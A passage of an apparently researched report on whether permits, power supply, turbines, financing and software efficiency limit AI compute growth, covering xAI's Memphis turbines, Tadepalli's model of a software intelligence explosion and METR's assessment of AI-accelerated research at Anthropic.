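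The research firm Data Center Watch found that local opposition delayed or cancelled at least 75 projects worth more than $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The number of active opposition groups rose from 396 to 833, it found. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue, however, that opposition mostly blocks rezonings that existed only on paper and rarely stops a funded project that is under way, though it can slow one down. They give Project Jupiter as an example of such a delay, and now expect its first power in 2029.

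### Scarce buildings and the price of speed

Companies don't publish how many chips they have in storage, so the evidence on idle chips is indirect. If chips were plentiful and buildings scarce, data centres would be full and tenants would pay extra to get in early, since a company with no chips to install would have little reason to do so. The consultancy DatacenterHawk reports roughly this pattern for the third quarter of 2026. Vacant capacity had nearly halved even though the supply of data-centre power had grown by almost two-thirds, and customers leased a record 18 gigawatts. One of the consultancy's regional directors said some tenants were paying a premium for faster delivery, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity*.

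If chips do sit idle and new chips keep improving at 49% a year, the earlier estimate of half a billion dollars lost per month is conservative. After one idle year, a buyer could get the same computing performance for about $20 billion, so the delay would have wasted roughly $10 billion, nearly $1 billion of it in the first month. These figures are illustrative, not measured losses.

Anthropic had the opposite problem in 2026, with more customers than its compute could serve. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explained in April that AI companies often have to buy computing capacity before they know how much demand there will be. At the time, Anthropic's paying users were hitting usage limits and outages. The company's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. Nobody can plan and build a gigawatt campus in five months, so the capacity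 for that growth had to come from existing data centres.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit the quarter before, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A company may have to pay a high price for compute it needs next month, even as compute ordered two years ahead keeps getting cheaper.

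The episode doesn't show that electricians or permits caused the shortage, because an unexpected fivefold rise in demand would exceed supply in any industry with lead times of a year or more. Human-gated tasks matter because they make up a large part of those lead times. Sevilla, in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, so another shortage may follow.

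### Growth since 2023

The amount of compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. A few signs point to a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

Most of the slowdown came around the start of 2024, before the disputes over grid queues, moratoria and electricians described in the last two sections became prominent. If those constraints had tightened enough to limit total compute, growth should have slowed again in 2025 and 2026, but no clear second slowdown has appeared. The largest sites are growing faster than total compute. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the record for electrical power every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

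Chip sales are an imperfect test, though, because they count chips when a customer buys them, which may be months before anyone switches them on. Chips also need less power per unit of compute each year, so if compute sold grows 2.5-fold and efficiency improves by a third, the new chips need about 1.9 times as much power as the previous year's. SynMax forecasts around 10 gigawatts of new American capacity in 2026, slightly below its 2025 figure. If that forecast were right, many chips would have to go abroad, replace older machines or wait for power. But it may be too low, since Knuhtsen and colleagues think capacity deliveries are accelerating and DatacenterHawk's figures also point to strong growth.

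How much compute a gigawatt supplies also depends on the work. AI agents read long documents and hold them in memory, so a chip's memory matters as much as its arithmetic speed for running them. By a measure that counts both, the world's AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, against 2.6-fold by arithmetic alone, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A Russian-language account, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), explains that Epoch AI expects this growth to slow because the next generation of chips should bring a smaller gain. Moving from Nvidia's H200 chip to its GB300 multiplied estimated capacity for such work eightfold, while moving from the GB300 to Rubin should multiply it only about 2.2-fold. This slowdown would come from the chips rather than from permits or labour. In one test, the GB300 also delivered only about half of its estimated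 output.

### Chips, money and a larger base

Much of the drop from sixfold to 2.5-fold growth happened because the base had grown, and sixfold growth is possible only from a small start. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia and Google chips together came to about 90,000 H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 and about 530,000 a year later, as Nvidia's H100 went into mass production. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100 equivalents of Google's processors, double its figure for the previous quarter and nearly four times the combined Nvidia and Google total for the last quarter of 2023.

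Chip production has also had limits. In 2025 the constraint was high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processors, and advanced packaging, the step that joins the two, rather than the processors themselves, according to an Epoch AI analysis from March 2026. Companies that couldn't get either would have bought fewer chips no matter how many data centres were ready. Memory makers and packaging plants also need new factories, so part of this limit comes from construction and permits, but the delay happened in the semiconductor industry and began years earlier.

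Money is harder to rule out as a constraint. An article in The Information introducing a panel of executives from three companies that rent out AI chips argues that capital is becoming the main bottleneck. It cites a McKinsey projection that data-centre demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, at a total cost of nearly $7 trillion. The five largest American buyers of computing equipment were on course to spend more on it in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in.

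Anthropic's borrowing suggests that money was easier to find than sites with power. The company announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Most of the money paid for Google's chips, and Broadcom, which helps make them, promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion and 8.5% on $4.5 billion with no guarantee. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. It also notes that an empty field is no substitute for a site with a large power connection, permits and equipment, which is one reason Anthropic's partner worked with several developers at once.

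That may not last. For compute to keep growing 2.5-fold a year while each dollar buys 49% more compute each year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year. AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so three more years at that rate would take it to nearly $5 trillion. Investors could refuse to fund this growth well before then, even if every permit arrived on time. A slowdown in the late 2020s would look much the same in the growth figures whether money or human-gated tasks caused it, so an observer would have to look at prices to tell which was responsible. Powered sites would sell cheaply if money were short, but would be very expensive if human-gated tasks were the limit.

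## Can developers avoid the delays by paying more, moving or making their own power?

The simplest reply to the worry that powered sites will become very expensive is that AI companies can afford them. Electricity is a small part of the cost of AI, so a developer in a hurry can pay several times the usual price and still profit. Anson Ho and three colleagues took the optimistic side in a December 2025 article, which Epoch AI's *AI energy use* lists under the line "Why power is less of a bottleneck than you think".

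### A small share of the bill

A campus with a gigawatt of servers draws about 1.3 gigawatts in all, or 11.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year. At an assumed price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $570 million. The $30 billion of hardware costs $6 billion a year if it lasts five years, and the other $14 billion costs a little under $1 billion a year over fifteen years. Electricity is 7.6% of the total yearly cost.

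If an input makes up a share s of total cost and its price is multiplied by m, total cost rises by s × (m − 1). Tripling the price of electricity therefore adds about 15% to total cost.

The same reasoning applies to a developer that builds its own power plant. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a plant for an isolated campus with a gigawatt of servers at about $5 billion. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, estimate that renting out a gigawatt of AI servers brings in $10 billion to $12 billion a year. The plant pays for itself if it opens the campus about five and a half months sooner. If the plant cost twice as much, the campus would have to open about eleven months sooner.

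SemiAnalysis also gives a much higher figure, $100 billion a year per gigawatt, for developers that sell access to their own models, but the argument does not depend on it. At that rate, the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data centres in the world at the end of 2025 would earn $3 trillion a year, so the figure can only be true of the best models on busy servers.

Buyers will pay more for power because it is a small share of their costs, yet a lack of it can stop a whole project. Whether the extra money produces extra power depends on the sellers.

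### Generating power on site

Behind-the-meter power is electricity that a customer generates on its own site instead of drawing it from the grid. At the end of 2025, Pandey and colleagues compared the main options, all of which run on natural gas.

| Equipment | Cost per kilowatt | Delivery and installation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroderivative turbines (jet engines adapted for use on the ground) | $1,700–2,000 | 18–36 months to deliver, 2–4 weeks to install | Full order books |
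| Small industrial turbines | $1,500–1,800 | 12–36 months to deliver | Slower to start, so less useful as backup |
| Piston engines | $1,700–2,000 | 15–24 months to deliver, up to 10 more to install the larger ones | Many machines to service |
| Fuel cells | $3,000–4,000 | Weeks to install | Cells wear out in 5–6 years |

A campus isolated from the grid must buy spare generators, because it can't draw on the grid's thousands of others when one fails. In Shackelford County, Texas, a campus with 1.4 gigawatts of servers will have 2.3 gigawatts of gas engines. The extra capacity is mostly to run the cooling on hot days and partly a reserve. At $3,000 a kilowatt, that ratio of engines to servers gives $4.9 billion per gigawatt of servers, close to SemiAnalysis's figure of $5 billion.

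On-site plants also need people to run them. A 2-gigawatt plant built from 5-megawatt engines needs at least 400 of them. If each engine needs a service every 2,000 hours, mechanics do about 34 services a week for as long as the plant runs.

Many developers therefore open the campus on gas power generated on site, keep negotiating with the utility, and turn the generators into backup when the grid connection arrives. OpenAI's Abilene campus has ten turbines with a combined 360 megawatts. On-site power suits training better than serving customers, because large training runs are already interrupted at times, so a brief power failure matters less.

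Developers who use bridge power still face other delays. Pandey and colleagues say that an air permit for on-site generators can take a year or more, even in Texas. Regulators approve fuel cells more easily because they emit few pollutants apart from carbon dioxide, though Project Jupiter is still waiting for its permit. The electricity also has to pass through transformers before it reaches the servers. A manager at OpenAI told The Information that transformers were so hard to get in 2025 that the company had almost considered assembling its own.

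Solar panels with batteries need no turbine and no air permit, but they take a lot of land. Suppose panels in a sunny place average a quarter of their rated output. A campus drawing 1.3 gigawatts then needs 5.2 gigawatts of panels, plus about 21 gigawatt-hours of batteries to cover 16 hours without strong sun. At six acres a megawatt, the panels cover about 31,000 acres, about 22 times the area of Project Jupiter. If panels cost $1,000 a kilowatt and batteries $150 a kilowatt-hour, together they cost about $8 billion. A rich developer could pay that and save on fuel for decades, but it would still have to find the land, win the zoning votes and hire electricians to wire the panels.

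### The queue for turbines

Buyers are already spending heavily on gas turbines, but orders exceed what factories can make. Global orders reached about 103 gigawatts in 2025, up 72% in a year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years* (2026). Factories can make only 60 to 70 gigawatts a year, and the average American wait is now six years, according to cash.ch's *Flugzeugtriebwerke für KI*, a Swiss report on the trade in used turbines. GE Vernova, one of the three dominant makers, had orders and reserved slots for 122 gigawatts by October 2026, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova* (2026), which is about five years of production at the 24 gigawatts a year it has promised to reach.

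Average turbine prices rose from roughly $2,000 to $3,000 a kilowatt in six months, according to research by the Electric Power Research Institute that Utility Dive published in March 2026.

As with electricians, paying more at first only moves turbines from one buyer to another. AI companies benefit because electric utilities can't bid as much. If 10 gigawatts of new American data centres a year all ran on their own turbines, with as many spares as the Shackelford campus, they would need about 16 gigawatts of turbines, a quarter of what the world makes each year. AI companies could probably outbid other buyers for that share. If their needs doubled twice, they would have to buy the world's entire current annual output.

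Higher prices also encourage manufacturers to make more turbines, but expanding production takes years. The investment bank Jefferies expects capacity to reach 87 gigawatts a year by 2028 and 111 by 2030, still below demand of 129. Expansion is slow partly because only four Western companies cast the blades, which have to survive extreme heat. The Oak Ridge report also lists shortages of people skilled in precision casting, coatings and repair. A developer that buys a turbine to avoid the shortage of grid engineers therefore still depends on scarce workers, but in a different field.

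Manufacturers are also cautious about expanding because they remember the last boom. Pandey and colleagues note that GE shipped more than 60 gigawatts of turbines in 2001, about as much as the whole industry can make today. Orders then collapsed. At the end of 2025, Siemens Energy was planning to raise output by half without enlarging its factories. Attitudes may be changing. Siemens Energy executives now think high demand could last until 2035 (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*), and the Italian maker Ansaldo has returned to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). Large turbines therefore look like a hard limit on AI developers for the next two or three years and an expensive input after that.

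Developers who can't wait buy smaller or older machines. cash.ch reports that two used 14.5-megawatt turbines sold for $12.5 million. New ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to arrive. But the stock of used turbines is limited, and an analyst at the research firm Enverus doubts that it can make up much of the delay.

### xAI in Memphis

xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, which is now part of SpaceX, built the first phase of Colossus, its data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024. It got round the grid by renting equipment, including 16-megawatt turbines small enough to travel by lorry and 34 gas engines on trailers, and it used Tesla batteries to smooth the supply. Because the machines already existed, xAI did not have to wait for a factory to build them.

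xAI also skipped the air permit. The Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), whose lawyers represent opponents of the project, gives a timeline in *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. In August 2024 the center asked the county health department for any permits covering the turbines, and the department had none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines. Aerial photographs in April showed 35, and thermal images showed more than 30 running, although the mayor had said that only 15 were. After opponents threatened to sue in June, xAI removed the turbines its application didn't cover. The county approved the other 15 on 2 July, months after Colossus had started running.

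For Colossus 2, also in Memphis, xAI put the power plant about a mile away in Southaven, Mississippi, which has a different regulator. An affiliate bought the land on 16 July 2025. That month, Mississippi's environmental agency told the company that turbines on trailers counted as mobile and needed no permit. xAI installed and started 27 of them between August and December, according to the complaint Earthjustice (2026) filed for the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

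xAI got official approval quickly once it asked. It applied on 14 January 2026 to run 41 permanent turbines, and the agency approved the plant eight weeks later, on 10 March, although nobody had spoken in favour at the public hearing in February. An xAI official had discussed the data centre at the White House a week before the approval, according to Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*.

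The NAACP sued over xAI's temporary turbines in April, and the Justice Department asked the court to throw the case out, calling such suits a threat to national security. Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October (IBTimes UK, *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*). On 30 October she also rejected xAI's own motion and found that the turbines weren't mobile sources (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). On 30 November the government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026). xAI, now called SpaceXAI, says it will remove its 69 temporary turbines by July 2027 as it moves to a permanent 1.2-gigawatt plant (TecnoAndroid, *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*, 2026).

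The lawsuit hasn't stopped the turbines so far, and whether it does depends on which remedy the court chooses. The NAACP wants penalties of up to $124,400 a day for each violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). If the judge counted each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation every day for a year, the bill would be about $1.2 billion. The turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts, enough for roughly 300 megawatts of servers, which would rent for more than $3 billion a year, so even the maximum fine would be worth paying. But the NAACP has also asked for an injunction to shut the turbines down, which xAI couldn't avoid by paying. Judge Brown hadn't ruled on that request by the end of October.

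The company treats other permits in much the same way. According to Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*, it began building on about 30 acres in Southaven without the permits that protect local water from construction runoff, and told investors the fines might reach $6.1 million. The data centre planned there would cost $20 billion.

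Colossus is good evidence that a determined company can get hundreds of megawatts within months, but weaker evidence that the whole industry can. xAI relied on a small stock of rental machines and on regulators who accepted the trailer argument. In January 2026 the EPA stated that portable and temporary turbines do need permits, so that argument will be harder for the next developer to make. Much of the harm also fell on the neighbours. The complaint estimates that the 27 turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which cause smog.

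### Using less power at the right moment

Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so lines and power plants have spare capacity the rest of the time. A 2025 Duke University study found that American grids could take nearly 100 gigawatts of new large users if those users cut their annual consumption by about 0.5%. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, this would require no new power supply or line upgrades.

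Half a percent of a year is about 44 hours at full power. A campus could cover those hours with batteries or its own generators, or delay some of its training. If it switched off instead, it would lose about $55 million in rent per gigawatt, about 1/200 of what it would earn by opening a year earlier.

Planners assume that every large user will draw its full power at the worst moment, and they won't plan around promised cuts that they can't verify, according to CSIS's *Power Access for AI*. If a data centre failed to cut its use as promised on the hottest day of the year, other customers could lose power. CSIS describes trials meant to show whether data centres can be relied on to make these cuts, including one in which the company Verrus showed fast cuts on a 70-megawatt test site. The paper's author also advises Emerald AI, which is taking part in such trials, and so has an interest in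 their success. Approvals seem to be a bigger problem than the technology. Utilities and regulators have to write new connection standards, and FERC has already turned down PJM's plan to reward flexible users with earlier connections.

Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, thinks neither flexible connections nor generators beside data centres are fixing the problem, because both face technical, regulatory and economic hurdles, according to ITPro's *AI data center growth stymied by power constraints*. The Duke figure is also a national total, while data centres cluster in a few regions where local lines may be full, and the spare capacity can be used only once.

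### Moving somewhere easier

Texas has long attracted developers with quick approvals, but power there is becoming harder to get. According to Pandey and colleagues, data centres in the state requested tens of gigawatts a month in the year to late 2025, and the grid operator approved just over one gigawatt in total. Oracle has talked of 20 buildings at Abilene, but the grid can supply only eight until new transmission lines open.

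To speed up new power supply, Louisiana's utility regulator adopted a fast track in December 2025, the Lightning Directive, which lets utilities skip a rule meant to make them look for the cheapest source of power. Meta is building a $50 billion campus in the state, and its utility, Entergy, is already putting up three gas plants for it. The regulator was due to vote on seven more on 16 December 2026. WWNO's *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote* (2026) reports that on 2 December three local groups asked a judge to block the vote, arguing that the regulator adopted the directive without telling the public what it would change. The regulator replies that the directive "was not a rule change". If the groups win, the fast track will have caused a delay.

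Other regions have their own problems. Suppliers delivered only 850 megawatts of data-centre power across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in roughly the first half of 2026, 11% less than a year earlier, ITPro reports. The Gulf states have cheap energy and money to invest, but Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could disrupt both construction and Gulf investment in AI. American companies also need their government's cooperation there, since in 2023 it began requiring licences to export advanced chips to the region.

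China is adding power much faster than the United States. In 2025 it added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of large-scale generation and storage, according to the Tech Trenches newsletter *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*. As the newsletter notes, the two figures aren't directly comparable. Wind and solar farms produce far less than their rated power on average. If China's average a sixth of it, the 2025 additions would supply about 72 gigawatts, still more than the full rated capacity of the American additions. American developers can't simply move to China, because both governments restrict who may supply and run advanced chips there. But slow grid growth results from national institutions, so an argument for a limit on AI scaling that rests on American grid queues applies less well to Chinese developers.

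A developer can also split one computing job across many sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, each using whatever power is available nearby, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt campuses first. A dozen sites need a dozen sets of approvals, but a refusal would stop one site instead of the whole project.

Developers could also put data centres in orbit, where satellites can stay in sunlight almost all the time and don't need a county board's approval. Google plans to launch prototypes in early 2027 and would use orbital data centres for training, which can tolerate a slow connection to the ground, according to JLW Newsletter's *Energy & AI Infrastructure*. It cites launch costs, communication delays and maintenance as reasons to doubt that this will be practical at scale soon. If the satellites weigh 20 kilograms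 for each kilowatt they supply, a gigawatt of capacity would weigh 20,000 tonnes. Launching it would cost $30 billion at $1,500 a kilogram, as much as the computer hardware, or $4 billion at $200 a kilogram, less than a gas plant. Technicians could not replace failed parts, and each launch would still need a licence.

### Fifty gigawatts or five hundred

Many analysts still expect power to hold AI back. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* treats electricity as the tightest constraint on American compute, and Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports a similar warning from Goldman Sachs. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, says American AI data centres are on course to grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 by 2030, and that the same pace would bring them to 500 by 2035, more than all the electricity Americans now buy. The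 starting figure looks low next to Epoch AI's estimate of 30 gigawatts worldwide. A higher starting figure would make the growth to 50 less steep and the projection for 2035 less reliable.

Fifty gigawatts seems achievable for companies willing to pay. The Duke study found room for twice that much, and developers can also add turbines, engines and fuel cells.

Growing from 50 to 500 gigawatts in five years would take 90 gigawatts of new steady power every year. That is more than the output of the wind and solar farms China added in 2025. Even without spare turbines, it is four-fifths of what Jefferies expects the world's turbine factories to produce in 2030.

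## Can better software replace new data centres?

Developers who can't connect 90 gigawatts a year can try to get more out of the chips they already have. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. If a new model does the same job with half the calculations, a one-gigawatt campus can do the work of a two-gigawatt one without new county approval. Tadepalli estimates that AI software becomes about 2.5 times as efficient each year, and sales of compute have been growing at roughly the same rate. If both trends held, effective compute would grow about sixfold a year. If construction stopped and software kept improving at the same rate, it would still grow about 2.5-fold a year.

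But software has improved at that rate only while new hardware was also arriving, and some of the gain may depend on that hardware.

### The price of an old score

The most striking evidence for software progress is how quickly AI gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research for Epoch AI, tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

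These are costs of matching a score that some model has already reached, not of setting a new record. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

Better chips and changing profit margins also account for part of the fall. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score drops 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competitors catch up. Some of the fall may also come from investors covering AI companies' losses, but the price data can't show how much. Tadepalli cites an estimate that, with the effect of better hardware removed, the cost of a fixed score on the science exam fell about 3.2-fold a year for models that anyone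 can download, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8.

Models that take little compute to run also often take a lot of compute to develop. A developer can train a small model on a large one's answers (distillation), or train a small model for longer than usual so that it can replace a larger one. According to research that Tadepalli cites, cutting the compute needed to run a model tenfold this way takes 10 to 100 times as much compute in training. A developer with a fixed stock of chips would soon run out of such savings.

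### What a software intelligence explosion requires

Software could do much more than soften a construction slowdown if AI systems did the research that improves them. The result could be a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress with fixed hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. Better AI would do more research, which would produce better AI, and each round would take less time than the one before. A shortage of electricians or slow permits could not hold back this acceleration, because it would not need new data centres.

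Tadepalli works out when this would happen, using a model of AI research with the same structure as weak-link models of the whole economy.

1. Research consists of many tasks, such as writing code, designing experiments and interpreting results. The tasks are complements (σ is below 1), so extra work on one can't fully make up for a shortage of another.
2. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. People do the rest.
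3. Efficiency is the output of one unit of compute on the tasks that AI can do. With a fixed number of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce. Doing a task better for the same cost also counts as efficiency.
4. Research improves AI, which raises both capability and efficiency. But ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last.

If efficiency rises sharply but capability doesn't improve, a laboratory has millions of AI workers for a task such as coding, but people still have to do everything else, and output is limited by the ceiling described earlier. If only capability improves, AI can do nearly every task, but the same chips have to cover all of them with no more AI workers than before. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, because extra progress in one can't make up for too little in the other.

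Tadepalli tests each condition with a ratio of growth rates:

efficiency returns = (growth of efficiency) / (growth of research effort)

capability returns = (rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

If efficiency returns are exactly 1, each doubling of cumulative research doubles the AI workforce, which is just enough to keep progress steady. Progress accelerates above 1 and slows below it. Capability returns measure how much each doubling of research raises the ceiling that human-only tasks impose. An explosion requires both returns to exceed 1.

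### An estimate close to the threshold

Tadepalli measures research effort by the number of staff at leading AI companies, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Tadepalli's efficiency figure pools four estimates, with half the weight on the first. The last column shows each estimate divided by the growth in staff, using continuous growth rates (0.92 for 2.5-fold a year and 0.86 for 2.4-fold).

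| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model at a fixed score, without the effect of better hardware | 3.2-fold | 1.36 |
| Compute needed to train a language model to a fixed standard | 2.7-fold | 1.15 |
| Compute needed to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |
| Training gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |
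| Weighted average | 2.5-fold | 1.07 |

The 1.1-fold estimate comes from *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and others, who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that work better in larger training runs contributed a 2,700-fold gain, which leaves about 2.6-fold over eleven years for everything else. The estimate is probably too pessimistic as a forecast for fixed hardware, because developers could still look for innovations that work well at today's scale. But it suggests that growth in hardware drove much of the measured software progress.

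Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from time horizons, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses to track progress. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of attempts. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli combines this with the split of working hours between short and long tasks in METR's test suite, and finds that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli counts only 46% of the growth in time horizons, because the rest came from more training compute. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

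Capability returns stay above 1 when either of two assumptions is changed, but not when both are. With σ at zero, they are about 1.35. The estimate of how work divides between short and long tasks rests on just 15 tasks longer than four hours, and including all tasks longer than one hour lowers the returns to about 1.4. Making both changes lowers them to about 0.5. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks.

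Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from its plausible range. Capability returns fell between 0.60 and 8.22 in 95% of them, and efficiency returns between 0.45 and 2.52. Both exceeded 1, producing an explosion, in 49% of the simulations. In another 37%, only capability returns exceeded 1. Tadepalli warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect scattered and noisy data. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

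At the central estimate, an explosion would also build up slowly. Once efficiency determines the rate of progress, each doubling of cumulative research speeds up progress by only about 5%. If efficiency returns were 2.2, each doubling would more than double the rate.

In this model, the human share of AI research is less of an obstacle than the number of AI workers that existing chips can run, provided the human share keeps shrinking.

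### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run AI researchers. A real laboratory also needs chips to train its next AI model and to run experiments, in which researchers train trial models to test ideas. Chips running AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time. Tadepalli names experiment compute as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks and leaves it for later work.

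If a laboratory has enough chips for ten large experiments a month and its AI workforce grows a hundredfold, it will have far more ideas to test but can still run only ten experiments. The extra researchers help only by choosing better experiments and learning more from each one.

Tadepalli reports that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu reached two conflicting estimates of how easily research labour can replace research compute. When they counted all research compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes replacement easy. At that value, if labour and compute had equal weight, 100 times as many researchers using the same chips would produce about 35 times as much research. When they counted only experiments at the scale of the largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, making it indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless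 the number of experiments grows too.

The right estimate depends on whether ideas that work in small models also work in large ones. If they usually do, researchers can run thousands of small tests on existing chips. If many ideas can be judged only at full size, progress is limited by the number of full-size tests researchers can run, which falls as models grow unless compute grows too.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more optimistic about software. They assume that AI research is fully automated and, by Tadepalli's account, estimate that each doubling of research input yields one to four doublings of software efficiency. But such estimates come from years when the numbers of researchers and experiments were both growing, so they apply to fixed hardware only if extra researchers can substitute for extra experiments. Tadepalli's paper also includes a calculation from Anson Ho and Whitfill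 that counts experiment compute as a research input. This raises the growth of research effort from 0.86 to about 1.15 and lowers efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.80, which is too low for an explosion.

Supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis accept part of this. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's work, considers the possibility that software would improve only half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve the returns, lowering Tadepalli's figure from 1.07 to about 0.5, and "could very plausibly block" an explosion.

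However, more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments of a given size, and better researchers can stop failing experiments early. The question remains open because no laboratory has yet had a vastly larger research workforce without new chips.

### Data from real work

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips might lack suitable training data. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that AI companies have no record of how people do most jobs. The internet has plenty of writing about work but little of the work itself. Code is the main exception, because programs are text. For most other jobs, Reed compares training on internet text to teaching a system chess from commentary instead of games.

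Reed argues that better learning algorithms don't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulations don't help either, because researchers inside a data centre can't tell whether a system has improved at a job they don't understand. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on a popular coding benchmark. Other information, such as what customers will pay for, exists only once a product reaches them. Reed doesn't deny that AI could automate AI research, but does deny that the resulting system would quickly become good at everything else. On this view, AI companies have to use their systems in hospitals, factories and offices to make them more capable, so the need for permission and cooperation from people there would limit AI progress as well as the income from it.

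Forethought answers a similar objection by distinguishing trained systems from the methods that train them. The same learning method mastered both chess and Go, although a system trained only on chess can't play Go. Humans evolved their way of learning while hunting on the savanna, and it also works for mathematics. Automated researchers could therefore develop a far better learning method using only digital tasks, then apply it to real jobs with modest amounts of data. If 1,000 people in each occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience per occupation.

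Forethought expects data problems to slow an explosion. Once AI invents new techniques, it will have no large body of human writing to learn them from, and producing training data better than any human's will be harder than collecting what experts already know. But if each obstacle lengthens every step by the same proportion, progress still accelerates. Steps that would have taken twelve, six and three months might take eighteen, nine and four and a half.

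That argument holds only if the handicap is constant. If supplying data for each step were twice as hard as for the one before, every step in the example would take twelve months or more and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought offers reasons to expect a constant handicap but no measurements. It also says that data shortages might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

The four-month estimate also depends on workers and their employers cooperating. Companies often treat their data as their main advantage over competitors and refuse to let AI developers train on it. Forethought expects high prices and exclusive agreements to persuade them, and guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of an explosion. This is plausible for a software firm, but less so for a hospital, which has to protect patients' privacy and has no competitor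 about to put it out of business.

### Inside Anthropic

The best evidence on how much AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff from mid-August to late October 2026. According to extracts quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

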